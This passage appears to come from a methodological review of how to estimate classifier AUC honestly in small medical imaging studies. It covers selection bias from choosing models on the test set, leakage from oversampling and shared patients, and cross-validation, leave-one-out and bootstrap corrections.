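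Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also showed that fixed settings can fail when class sizes vary. With an average of four images per class, one method with fixed settings had a balanced accuracy of 60.8% when every class had the same number of images. When the numbers varied as they do in real patients, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, below the 50.1% that the pretrained models reached without any labeled images. Their own method fell only from 63.0% to 60.2%. It uses a formula to set the strength of the penalty for each class from the number of images in that class, so the setting adapts to the sample without tuning.

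Other recent comparisons are less relevant to a study with 28 positive training patients. *TabPack* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2026) matched extensively tuned networks using default settings, but on medium to large tables. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), a soil-mapping study, notes that most of the influential benchmarks used much larger samples than its own. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) covers small medical image datasets. It found that networks tuned by cross-validation and networks tuned on a single validation group had similar test performance, but it did not compare either with untuned networks.

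### Tracing where a setting came from

Many papers say only that the researchers fixed their settings because the sample was small, which does not tell a reader where the settings came from. These questions do:

- Which patients did the earlier study use, and are any of them in the present test set? The same hospital with overlapping dates suggests that some are. The question also applies to a pretrained encoder. Romero and colleagues pretrained one on other images from ChestX-ray14 and made sure that none of them were in the emphysema data.
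- How did the earlier researchers choose the value? They may have used validation patients, cross-validation or the test set, or copied it from a still older paper.
- Is the setting a number or a rule that needs validation patients? If it is a rule, what did the researchers use instead?
- How many training cases and positive cases did the earlier study have, and what was its batch size? These give the number of updates, which can then be compared with the new study's.
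- What did the researchers change, including in the preparation of the data, and what had they seen when they changed it?
- Who made the split, and how many earlier studies have reported results on the same test patients?
- Is there a protocol or a dated version of the code from before anyone scored the test set?

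## How choices made on the test set raise the AUC

Researchers who train a network more than once have to choose which version to report. They would normally use the validation AUC to choose, but in the 200-patient study the only patients outside the training set are the 60 test patients. If the researchers train ten networks, score them all on those 60 patients and report the highest AUC, they are using the test set as a validation set. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) describes a test set used this way as "an implicit part of the training process". This biases the reported AUC upward, and a short formula gives the approximate size of the bias.

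### How researchers come to choose on the test set

The most common way of choosing on the test set is probably to check the test result after every epoch and report the best one. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found that in most papers on metric learning, which trains networks to judge how alike two images are, researchers had no validation set, checked the test accuracy at regular intervals and reported the best value. Others trained for a preset number of steps without making clear how they had chosen it. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, also found that papers on neural networks for recommending products usually did not describe the number of epochs or the stopping rule.

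Some papers openly report choosing a model by its test score. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) quotes a study of gesture recognition that kept the weights "with the highest test accuracy". A validation set does not always prevent this. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026) saved the 24 best versions of a network according to validation data, then scored all 24 on the test set and reported the best, because accuracy on the two sets differed by up to four points and both had few images per class. Gaps of that size can easily arise by chance in small sets, and choosing on the test set favors versions that scored well by chance. The bias worked against the paper's own method, which averaged the weights of several versions chosen only on validation data.

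Choosing a decision threshold on the test set leaves the AUC unchanged but inflates measures that depend on the threshold, such as accuracy. *MS-DKC* (2026) warns of this for DRIVE, a public set of retinal photographs with only 20 training and 20 test images.

### The size of the bias

Suppose k networks all have the same true AUC, A. Their test AUCs differ from A by chance, with standard error σ. Part of that error is shared, because an easy group of test patients raises every network's AUC, and the rest is specific to each network. If the correlation between any two test AUCs is ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the specific part has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

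The shared part moves all k networks together, so it can't affect which one comes out on top, and over many studies it averages zero. The winner is the network with the largest specific error. The average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution is a known number, m_k, so

average AUC of the best network − A ≈ σ√(1 − ρ) × m_k

Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, prove that the factor √(1 − ρ) holds for normally distributed estimates with equal correlations. They studied gene activity, where researchers pick the largest of thousands of estimated effects.

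With 10 positive and 40 negative test patients and a true AUC of 0.70, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of σ = 0.100. If ten networks all have this true AUC and their errors are independent, the best one scores 0.70 + 0.100 × 1.54 = 0.85 on average, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.8, the excess is multiplied by √0.2 = 0.45 and the best scores 0.77 on average.

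| Networks tried | m_k | Best AUC if ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Choosing the best of ten attempts with independent errors adds 0.15 to the test AUC, and another 90 attempts add only 0.10. Selection also inflates the AUC of useless classifiers, those with a true AUC of 0.5. For these, σ is 0.103, so the best of ten independent ones scores about 0.66.

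A confidence interval doesn't correct for the inflation, because it is centered on the inflated AUC. The Hanley–McNeil interval around an AUC of 0.85 runs from 0.70 to 1.00. A true AUC of 0.70 lies at its lower end, and many such intervals would exclude it.

The formula probably overstates the bias somewhat in very small test sets. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared the excess predicted by a normal model with the actual excess when choosing among language model configurations or small classifiers by accuracy. The actual excess was typically 0.60 times the predicted one with 16 test items in total, and 0.96 times with 1,024. The normal curve includes extreme values that a bounded score can't reach, so the table's 0.93 and 0.95 are probably too high.

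If the networks also differ in quality, the search does find a better one. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows that the excess then shrinks by a factor of √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If the true AUCs of the ten networks vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and ρ is 0.8, then λ is 0.55. The winner's true AUC averages 0.757 and its test AUC averages 0.803, an excess of 0.046, compared with 0.069 if all ten had been equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) concludes that selection bias is mainly a small-sample problem, because it builds up while the candidates are close together and hardly grows once one is clearly ahead.

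### Epochs, seeds, designs and splits

How much a search inflates the AUC depends on ρ, which depends on what the researchers vary. Neighboring epochs of one training run have nearly the same weights, so their AUCs are highly correlated, and picking the best of 50 epochs inflates the AUC much less than picking the best of 50 separate networks. AUCs are usually less correlated between networks that have different designs or were trained on differently prepared images.

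Choosing among splits inflates the AUC more than choosing among networks on one test set, because the test patients change as well. In the 200-patient study, two random test sets of 60 share 18 patients on average, so ρ is about 0.3. If the true AUC is 0.70, σ is 0.091 with 12 positive and 48 negative patients, and the best of ten splits gives an AUC of about 0.82. The best of ten networks on one fixed test set gives about 0.76 if ρ is 0.8.

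Viakhirev and colleagues used 64 exam questions to pick the best of eight configurations of a language model. The winner's measured accuracy was 3.1 points too high when all eight configurations answered the same questions, and 18.9 points too high when each answered a separate set of eight. Across all their comparisons, the excess was typically 4.9 times as large with separate test items as with shared ones, for the same total number of items.

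Picking the best seed on the test set can inflate the AUC even though every run uses the same design. Viakhirev and colleagues found that 16 classifiers differing only in their seed had true accuracies up to 2.4 points apart, but most of the best seed's apparent gain was still luck. When the test patients stay the same, the spread between seeds corresponds to σ√(1 − ρ). Sanchez and colleagues collected standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.024, at which picking the best of ten seeds would raise the AUC by 0.003 to 0.037.

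Researchers can avoid the bias by reporting the average AUC of all ten seeds instead of the best. If they want to report the best of several candidates, they can estimate how much its AUC is inflated from the saved scores, using a bootstrap that Tan and colleagues designed for gene studies. The researchers resample the test patients, find the network with the highest AUC in each resample, and subtract its AUC on the original test patients from its AUC in the resample. The average difference estimates the bias, and resampling whole patients preserves the correlation between networks. The researchers have to include every network they scored, even those they discarded.

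*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) separates the effect of training length from luck in choosing an epoch. It studied networks that detect intruders in computer systems, and found that the code of four published detectors made selections directly on test labels. To check whether some earlier epoch was better for all the networks, it also chose each network's epoch using the average test results of the 39 others. Most of the gain from choosing on the test set was specific to the individual network, so training all of them for a shorter time would not have reproduced it.

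Berk and colleagues trained networks on retinal images, and on the smallest dataset the validation and test AUCs differed by 0.13. A team with only one held-out group would have reported the higher AUC and could not have noticed the gap.

### Roth's experiments on 2,047 datasets

The largest set of measurements comes from *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), which used 2,047 public tabular datasets with yes/no outcomes. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct five-fold cross-validation and a version with one deliberate mistake, using the same folds. The difference between the two AUCs measures the effect of the mistake. Roth set aside half the datasets to check the results from the other half, and the main effects were almost identical in both.

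In one experiment, Roth compared several configurations from a pool of nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees, and kept the one that did best on the test data. Choosing the best of ten gave an AUC 0.040 higher than the clean pipeline's on average, and higher in 92% of the datasets. With a single configuration, and so no selection, the leaky pipeline scored 0.021 lower than the clean one. Roth attributes this to noise, but a difference that consistent over 2,047 datasets suggests that the two pipelines differed in something besides selection. The effect of selection may therefore be larger than 0.040.

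In another experiment, which compared whole algorithms, the gain was 0.013 whether there were one, five or 11 candidates. Roth counts this as selection bias too, but the gain with one candidate can't be selection bias because there was nothing to choose between.

Using the test data to decide when to stop training raised the AUC by 0.008 on average over all dataset sizes, and raised it in 76% of them. The small gain is consistent with the high correlation between neighboring steps of one training run. *The role of data partitioning* (2025), a study of networks for EEG recordings, describes stopping training and scoring the network on the same patients as a "minor but still relevant" form of leakage.

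The median dataset had about 1,900 records, many more than a study with 40 positive cases. Roth therefore repeated some of the experiments on samples of different sizes drawn from the larger datasets.

| Records | Best of several configurations | Best of ten seeds | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.247 |
| 100 | +0.083 | +0.105 | +0.212 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 | +0.177 |
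| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 | +0.109 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | not measured |

The rows up to 2,000 records come from 239 datasets (206 for oversampling), and the last row from 152. The gain from seeds almost disappears in large samples, as expected if it is due to chance. The gain from configurations levels off at nearly 0.04, because with 10,000 records the algorithms that score best on the test data are mostly those that really are better. The configuration column compares a pool of algorithms with a single one, so even at 50 records some of the 0.115 may be a real difference in quality.

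The seed results are hard to reconcile. In the experiment on all the datasets, choosing the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.045. In a separate experiment on 1,965 of them, it raised the AUC of random forests by 0.016, and choosing the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing because it reaches the same solution whatever the seed. By the formula, a gain of 0.137 at 50 records implies that the seeds' AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.089, nearly as much as changing all the test patients would produce. The seed in that experiment probably also changed the division into folds, which would make its results closer to choosing the best split. The 0.137 is therefore probably not the effect of a network's starting weights alone.

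Roth's main models were logistic regression and random forests, and none of the leakage experiments used neural networks, so applying the results to networks is an inference. The selection formula doesn't depend on the type of model, but ρ and the spread between seeds do, and both could be larger or smaller for a network trained on 28 positive scans.

### Whether similar models limit the damage

Some researchers think that reusing a test set does less harm than theory predicts. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied 66 models for ImageNet, a public collection of photographs whose test images many groups have reused for years. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They prove that this similarity between models reduces overfitting to the test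 set.

Putting their figures into the formula gives a correlation of (0.85 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.6. The excess is then √0.4 = 0.63 times the excess for independent models. With 10 positive and 40 negative patients, the best of ten networks with a true AUC of 0.70 would score 0.80 instead of 0.85. Keeping the excess below 0.02 would require a correlation above 0.98, which neighboring epochs might reach but separately designed networks probably would not.

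Choosing a model on the test set inflates accuracy less on ImageNet than in small clinical studies, mainly because ImageNet's test set is larger. With 50,000 test images, a model with 75.6% accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, so picking the best of 66 equally good, independent models would raise the reported accuracy by less than half a point. With 50 test patients, the standard error is 6.1 points, and the same search would raise the reported accuracy by 14 points, or by 9 if the models' results had a correlation of 0.6.

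When researchers built a new ImageNet test set in the same way as the old one, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. Roth takes the drop as evidence that repeated use of the old test set had inflated the earlier results, while Mania and colleagues conclude that overfitting played little or no part. The formula supports Mania and colleagues, since even choosing the best of 100,000 equally good, independent models would raise measured accuracy on 50,000 images by less than one point.

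The formula assumes that researchers fix their list of candidates in advance, but they often look at one result before designing the next network. Mania and colleagues note that the error grows roughly as √(log k) for a fixed list of k candidates, but can grow as √k in the worst case when a researcher bases each model on earlier test results. Going from ten attempts to 100 multiplies the first error by 1.4 and the second by 3.2. Researchers who stop changing their network when its test AUC passes a round number such as 0.80 are also choosing on the test set, which may help explain an excess of published AUCs just above such numbers.

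### Oversampling before the split

With few positive cases, researchers often balance the groups by copying positive patients (oversampling). This is safe if they split the patients first and copy only those in the training set. If they copy before splitting, the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets, and the network can classify that patient correctly because it memorized them during training.

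In the 200-patient study, each of the 40 positive patients would have to appear four times to balance the 160 negative ones, giving 320 records. If the researchers put 96 of these in the test set at random, about 97% of the positive test records would have at least one copy in the training set. *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* gives the general formula and shows that this risk grows as the sample shrinks and the imbalance increases.

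Oversampling had the largest effect in Roth's table, 0.247 at 50 records. Roth describes the procedure inconsistently. In one passage the copies stay inside the training data, where they would not cause leakage, but in another the oversampling comes before the split. The size of the effect fits oversampling before the split. SMOTE, which creates artificial positive patients by blending real ones, was no safer than plain copying in 777 imbalanced datasets.

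How much oversampling before the split inflates the AUC depends heavily on how well a model can memorize individual patients. In *Clinical, endoscopic, and pathological features of synchronous multiple early-stage colorectal cancer*, a study with 47 events, applying a version of SMOTE within the training part of each cross-validation fold gave an AUC of 0.780, and applying it before the split gave 0.783. The study's prediction model was a penalized logistic regression, which has little capacity to memorize patients. A neural network has much more, so oversampling before the split probably inflates its AUC more.

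Published examples show larger gaps. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* describes a model for predicting lung metastases in thyroid cancer, built on data from 9,738 patients, 212 of whom had lung metastases. The researchers resampled the data before cross-validation and reported an AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling, which discards negative patients instead of copying positive ones. If undersampling was roughly unbiased, oversampling added about 0.14 to the AUC. Another group measured a bias of 3% to 10% on a public set of recordings used to predict preterm birth.

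Researchers who set aside a test group can still train on its patients if they then oversample the whole dataset. In *Research on imbalance machine learning methods for MRT1WI soft tissue sarcoma data*, the researchers reserved 20% of the patients for testing, oversampled the whole dataset and drew 70% of the enlarged dataset for training. Each test patient therefore had at least a 70% chance of being in the training set, and one with two copies had a 91% chance.

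An untouched test set can expose such problems. In *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, a boosted-tree model with oversampling had a cross-validation AUC of about 0.94 and a test AUC of 0.64. Overfitting alone can't easily explain a gap of 0.30 if the cross-validation folds were clean, so it is worth checking whether artificial patients got into them. Models without resampling had the highest average test AUC.

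### Several images from one patient

If a hospital has five scans of each of its 40 positive patients and researchers randomly put 30% of the scans in the test set, more than 99% of the positive test scans will have another scan of the same patient in the training set. A network can learn to identify a patient by anatomy, or by marks left by the scanner, and reproduce the diagnosis from training. Researchers prevent this by assigning all of a patient's scans to the same set, as in the official ChestX-ray14 split, which lowered one group's AUC.

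Unlike the selection bias, this bias remains even if the researchers fix all their settings in advance and score the test set once. Counting scans instead of patients also overstates the number of positive cases, so the standard error is too small. Two hundred scans from 40 patients contain much less independent information than 200 scans from 200 patients.

Controlled experiments give only a rough idea of the size of the bias. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added exact copies of 20% of the test records to the training data in eight tabular datasets. The AUC rose by 0.015 on average, by 0.026 for random forests and by 0.007 for logistic regression. Several datasets were so easy that the clean AUC was already close to 1 and had little room to rise. Two scans of one patient are less alike than exact copies, but when the data are split by image, nearly every test scan, rather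 than 20%, may have another scan of the same patient in training. Sharma says the effect could be much larger when folds share images from the same patient. Roth tested groups shared between training and test data on only one dataset, about clicks on advertisements, and found an increase of 0.01, but expects more in clinical data.

Other ways of letting the test patients influence the model raise the AUC much less. Sharma and Roth both found almost no change when they standardized the measurements with averages computed from all patients instead of only the training patients. The effect was larger when the step used the outcomes, as in choosing predictors. Including the test patients' outcomes in that choice added 0.019 to the AUC in Sharma's experiments. In Roth's experiments with more than one predictor for every ten records, it added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10.

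Keeping each patient's data on one side of the split may not be enough when researchers combine public datasets, because the same sample can appear in several of them under different names. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding leakage in biomedical data, detected 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples in one collection, even in a workflow that held out whole studies for testing. That workflow kept copies from the same study together, but an ordinary random split put near-copies from different studies in both the training and test sets and raised the AUC.

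## Cross-validation and the bootstrap in place of a validation set

Researchers who use their test patients to choose a network can no longer use those patients to measure its performance fairly, but setting aside a validation set leaves fewer positive cases for training. Resampling eases this conflict by training many networks, each on a different part of the data, and scoring each one on patients it did not train on. The same patients can therefore help train some networks and test others, which takes more computing time but doesn't require additional patients.

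Resampling estimates the performance of a learning procedure rather than of a single trained network. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) defines the target as the performance of the complete procedure, including data preparation and the choice of settings. Any step that learns from patient data therefore has to be repeated in every round, using only that round's training patients.

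The table compares the main methods for the 200-patient study, with its 40 positive patients. Where a method chooses settings, it compares ten combinations.

| Method | Positives in each training set | Positives scored per round | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation, fixed settings | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, fixed settings | 36 | 4 | 10 |
| Five-fold cross-validation that chooses settings | 32 | 8 | 50 |
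| Nested cross-validation, five outer and four inner folds | 24 while choosing, then 32 | 8 | 205 |
| 100 random 70/30 splits, fixed settings | 28 | 12 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out | 39 or 40 | 1 or 0 | 200 |
| Bootstrap with 200 resamples | About 25 different patients, some repeated | All 40, or the 15 or so left out | 201 |

### Cross-validation with fixed settings

1. Fix every setting, including the number of epochs.
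2. Divide the 200 patients at random into five groups, or folds, each with 8 positive and 32 negative patients. Keep all of a patient's scans in one fold.
3. Train a network from new starting weights on four of the folds.
4. Score the 40 patients in the remaining fold once.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds.
6. Average the five AUCs, or pool the 200 scores and calculate one AUC.

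The result is fair for networks trained on 160 such patients, and probably slightly low for a final network trained on all 200. It is not fair if the researchers stop training in each round at the epoch where the network scores best on the held-out fold.

The two options in step 6 can give different answers. Averaging uses 8 × 32 = 256 pairs from each fold, or 1,280 in total. Pooling uses all 6,400 pairs, but four-fifths of them compare scores from different networks. If one network gives everyone higher scores than another, those comparisons partly reflect differences between the networks rather than between the patients.

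The random division into folds also strongly affects the cross-validated AUC when positives are scarce. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) used logistic regression to predict emergency cesarean delivery in samples of about 25 cases and 100 controls. Ten-fold cross-validation, run 50 times on one of these samples with only the division into folds changed, gave AUCs from 0.594 to 0.773. Averaging over 20 divisions each time narrowed the range to 0.669 to 0.707.

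A study with 40 positives should therefore repeat its cross-validation with different divisions and report the average. Repetition removes only the variation caused by how patients are divided and, as Baygin and colleagues point out, adds no new patients. More negative patients would not help much either. Minus (2023), in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, simulated rare outcomes and found that the bias and variability of the cross-validated AUC depended on the number of events, not on the event rate.

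### Cross-validation that chooses the settings

1. List the candidate combinations of settings.
2. Run cross-validation for each combination, using the same folds.
3. Keep the combination with the highest average AUC.
4. Train a final network on all the patients with that combination.

The highest average AUC in step 3 is optimistic because the same 40 positives were used to choose the winning combination and to estimate its AUC. The formula for choosing the best of several networks gives the approximate size of the bias. If ten combinations all have a true AUC of 0.80, and their estimates have a standard error of 0.044 and errors with a correlation of 0.8, the winner's estimated AUC will average about 0.83. This bias of about 0.03 is smaller than the bias from choosing on a small test set, because the choice uses all 200 patients.

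The best direct evidence on tuning this way comes from *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, in which Ljubomir Buturović compared three ways of tuning networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The tasks were detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays and malignant or premalignant skin lesions on photographs, where about 20% of the images were positive. For each sample of 100 to 3,000 images, a search program tried 50 combinations of settings, including the number of epochs. It scored them in one of three ways:

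- on a fixed validation set containing 20% of the images;
- on a new random 20% for each combination;
- by five-fold cross-validation.

Buturović then retrained the winning model on the whole sample and tested it on thousands of other images. The main result was the absolute difference between the model's validation AUC and its test AUC. Cross-validation gave a smaller difference than the fixed validation set in all 12 comparisons, and the table shows the reductions, each averaged over 25 runs.

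| Images in the sample | Pneumonia, ResNet-18 | Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | Pneumonia, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.011 |

With 100 images, the fixed validation set had 20 images and only four or five positives, so its AUC predicted the test result poorly. Drawing a new validation set for each combination was even worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, probably because the winning combination was often one with an easy validation set.

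The networks themselves differed much less. With 1,000 images or more, tuning by cross-validation changed the test AUC by at most 0.005 compared with the fixed validation set. With 100 images, it raised the AUC by 0.051 on pneumonia with ResNet-18 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.088) but by only 0.007 on skin lesions. The transformer gained 0.058 on pneumonia, but the interval included zero. So in a small study, cross-validation mainly gives researchers a better estimate of their network's performance and only sometimes produces a better network.

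The 50 combinations took 250 training runs instead of 50. That is feasible for small datasets, and Buturović ran the whole study on one desktop computer over several weeks. The researchers in the 200-patient study could cross-validate on their 140 training patients and still score the 60 test patients only once. Their validation AUC would then be based on 28 positives instead of six, reducing its standard error from about 0.12 to about 0.05.

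### Nested cross-validation

A team that cannot spare 12 positives for a separate test set can put the choice of settings inside each round of testing.

1. Divide the patients into five outer folds with 8 positives each.
2. Set one outer fold aside, which leaves 160 patients, 32 of them positive.
3. Divide these 160 into four inner folds and use them to cross-validate every combination of settings. Each inner network trains on 24 positives.
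4. Train a new network on all 160 with the best combination.
5. Score the outer fold once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds and average the five AUCs.

The patients in an outer fold play no part in choosing the settings of the network that scores them, so the average across outer folds is a fair estimate of how the whole procedure performs, including the search for settings. Baygin and colleagues note that the extra computing may add little if the researchers fixed everything in advance and have a large enough untouched test set.

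Calle, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of nested cross-validation, automated hyperparameter optimization, high-performance computing*, applied nested cross-validation to deep networks. They automated the search for settings because a person can't tune a network by hand in the same way in every outer fold, and may carry knowledge of one fold's results into the next. Their program tried nine random combinations of settings, including three network designs.

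One task was to recognize an enlarged heart on 4,960 chest X-rays from four public collections, each of which served as one outer fold. The four test accuracies were 0.79, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.82, averaging 0.75. Researchers who had held out only the last collection would have reported 0.82 and could not have known it was the highest of the four.

In another task, the networks identified three kinds of kidney tissue on optical scans of ten kidneys. In one round, the chosen settings averaged 0.93 accuracy in cross-validation on nine kidneys, but the network scored 0.73 on the tenth. Accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.96 across the ten kidneys, and the drop mostly reflects how much kidneys differ. The drop is too large to result from choosing among nine combinations of settings.

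Nested cross-validation doesn't protect against splitting the data by the wrong unit. When Calle and colleagues divided the kidney data by image, so that neighboring slices of one kidney were in different folds, the average accuracy was 1.00. Dividing by scan volume gave 0.97, and dividing by kidney gave 0.84.

The procedure produces five networks, possibly each with different settings, and none of them is the final one. Calle and colleagues then run ordinary cross-validation on all the data, pick the best combination of settings and train one network on everything. They expect this network to do better than the nested average because it learns from more data, but they have no patients left to test this on.

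### Repeated random splits

1. Fix every setting.
2. Draw a random split into 140 training patients (28 positive) and 60 test patients (12 positive).
3. Train a network and score the 60 test patients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 100 different splits.
5. Report the average and the spread of all 100 AUCs.

Bors, Abler and colleagues (2024) provide a good example in *Comparing various AI approaches to traditional quantitative assessment of the myocardial perfusion*. They predicted heart attacks, cardiac deaths and other major cardiac events from scans of blood flow in the heart in 234 patients, 47 of whom had an event. They drew 100 random splits, each with 175 training patients (35 positive) and 59 test patients (12 positive), and used the same splits for every model. They trained every neural network for 50 epochs. To balance the classes safely, they copied positive patients only after each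 split and only in the training set.

Their best network had an average AUC of 0.739 (95% confidence interval 0.725 to 0.753). A logistic regression on blood flow in 17 regions of the heart reached 0.734. The interval implies that the AUCs of single splits had a standard deviation of about 0.07. One split could easily have given 0.60 or 0.88, and the best of the 100 splits was probably above 0.90. Reporting the average kept the team from publishing the result of that best split, whether deliberately or by chance.

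The interval is easy to misread because Bors and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 100 results. It measures how precisely 100 splits estimate the average over all possible splits of these 234 patients, and running 400 splits on the same patients would halve its width. The Hanley–McNeil formula for 47 positives and 187 negatives gives an interval from about 0.65 to 0.83, which is six times as wide and a better guide to the AUC in another group of patients. The 0.739 was also the highest of 36 averages, from 12 models and three ways of measuring blood flow, so it is probably a little optimistic. A clearer report would give the average, the standard deviation or the middle 95% of the 100 AUCs, and an interval that reflects the number of patients.

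### Leave-one-out and the AUC of zero

1. Set one patient aside.
2. Train a network on the other 199 with fixed settings.
3. Score the patient who was set aside.
4. Repeat for all 200 patients, pool the scores and calculate one AUC.

With 200 patients, 40 of them positive, leave-one-out cross-validation makes good use of the scarce positives, because every network trains on at least 39 of them. But AUC compares positive patients with negative ones, so it cannot be computed from a single held-out patient and has to come from pooled scores, which can bias it. Suppose a model has learned nothing and gives every patient the prevalence in its training set. When the held-out patient is positive, 39 of the remaining 199 are positive, and the score is 0.196. When the held-out patient is negative, 40 of the 199 are positive, and the score is 0.201. Every negative patient therefore scores higher than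 every positive one, and the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this affects real models, because a model that finds little signal tends to predict close to the average risk. On random data, where a fair AUC would average 0.5, penalized logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbor method, whose predictions stay less close to the average, both averaged 0.48. The effect can also lead to a poor choice of settings, because it lowers the AUC of strongly regularized models most, and those are often the best for small samples.

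Larger folds reduce the problem, and giving every fold the same share of positives eliminates it. Forty positives and 160 negatives can be split evenly into five or ten folds, but 28 positives cannot be split evenly into five. Averaging the AUCs of the folds also avoids the problem, because the same network then scores both patients in every pair.

Austin and colleagues propose rebalanced leave-one-out when exact division is impossible. Each round also drops one random training patient whose outcome is the opposite of the held-out patient's. In the 200-patient study, every network would train on 39 positive and 159 negative patients. On 49 public datasets, rebalancing raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four analyses of published clinical data, it raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.021, so the bias it corrects is small when a model has found a clear signal.

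Smith and colleagues also found that leave-one-out gave AUCs that were too low, and tested a different remedy. They left out one positive and one negative patient, trained the model on the rest, and checked whether it ranked the two correctly, repeating this for every such pair. This avoids the bias, but with 40 positives and 160 negatives it requires training 6,400 models, which is easy for a regression but rarely practical for a neural network.

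### The bootstrap and the network that memorizes

Medical statisticians often prefer the bootstrap because it lets them develop the model on all the patients and then subtract the optimism. The usual version, by Frank Harrell, works as follows:

1. Train the model on all 200 patients and calculate its apparent AUC.
2. Draw 200 patients at random with replacement.
3. Train a new model on this resample and calculate its AUC on the resample.
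4. Calculate the same model's AUC on the original 200 patients.
5. Subtract the second AUC from the first to estimate the optimism.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few hundred times and subtract the average optimism from the apparent AUC.

The method works well for the regressions it was designed for. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, applied it to data on 2,188 heart attack patients. A logistic regression with eight predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.819 and a corrected AUC of 0.810. Even for regression, the correction tends to be too small when events are scarce, as Smith and colleagues found with five or fewer events per variable.

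For a neural network, the correction can fail almost completely. A resample contains about 63.2% of the original patients, some of them more than once, so step 4 tests the model mostly on patients it has already trained on. Suppose a network has memorized its training patients but learned nothing about the disease. It gives the positive training patients a score of 1, the negative ones a score of 0, and everyone else a random score in between.

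The network's apparent AUC is 1, and so is its AUC on each resample. On the original patients, it ranks a pair correctly if it trained on at least one of the two, because it scores memorized positives above unfamiliar patients and memorized negatives below them. If it trained on neither, which has probability 0.368 × 0.368 = 0.135, its ranking is random and is right half the time. The AUC in step 4 is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.93. The estimated optimism is 0.07, so the corrected AUC is 0.93, although the network's AUC on new patients is 0.5.

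Bradley Efron's .632 estimator tests each model only on the patients missing from its resample and combines the average result with the apparent AUC:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent AUC + 0.632 × left-out AUC

For the memorizing network, this is 0.368 × 1 + 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.68, which is still much too high. The .632+ estimator, by Efron and Robert Tibshirani, shifts the weight toward the left-out AUC as overfitting increases:

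R = (apparent AUC − left-out AUC) / (apparent AUC − 0.5)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

.632+ estimate = (1 − w) × apparent AUC + w × left-out AUC

R is 0 when the model does equally well on both groups and 1 when its apparent performance above chance is entirely due to overfitting. The memorizing network has R = 1 and w = 1, so its estimate is 0.50, which is correct. A network with an apparent AUC of 1 and a left-out AUC of 0.74 has R = 0.52 and w = 0.78, so its estimate is 0.80.

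In that second result, the formula still gives a weight of 0.22 to the apparent AUC, which is uninformative for a network that memorizes its patients. The left-out AUC is probably too low, because each network trains on only about 25 different positives. Iba and colleagues found that .632+ did relatively well in small samples, except for penalized regressions, but they tested no neural networks. Repeated cross-validation doesn't use the apparent AUC, so it is the safer choice for a network.

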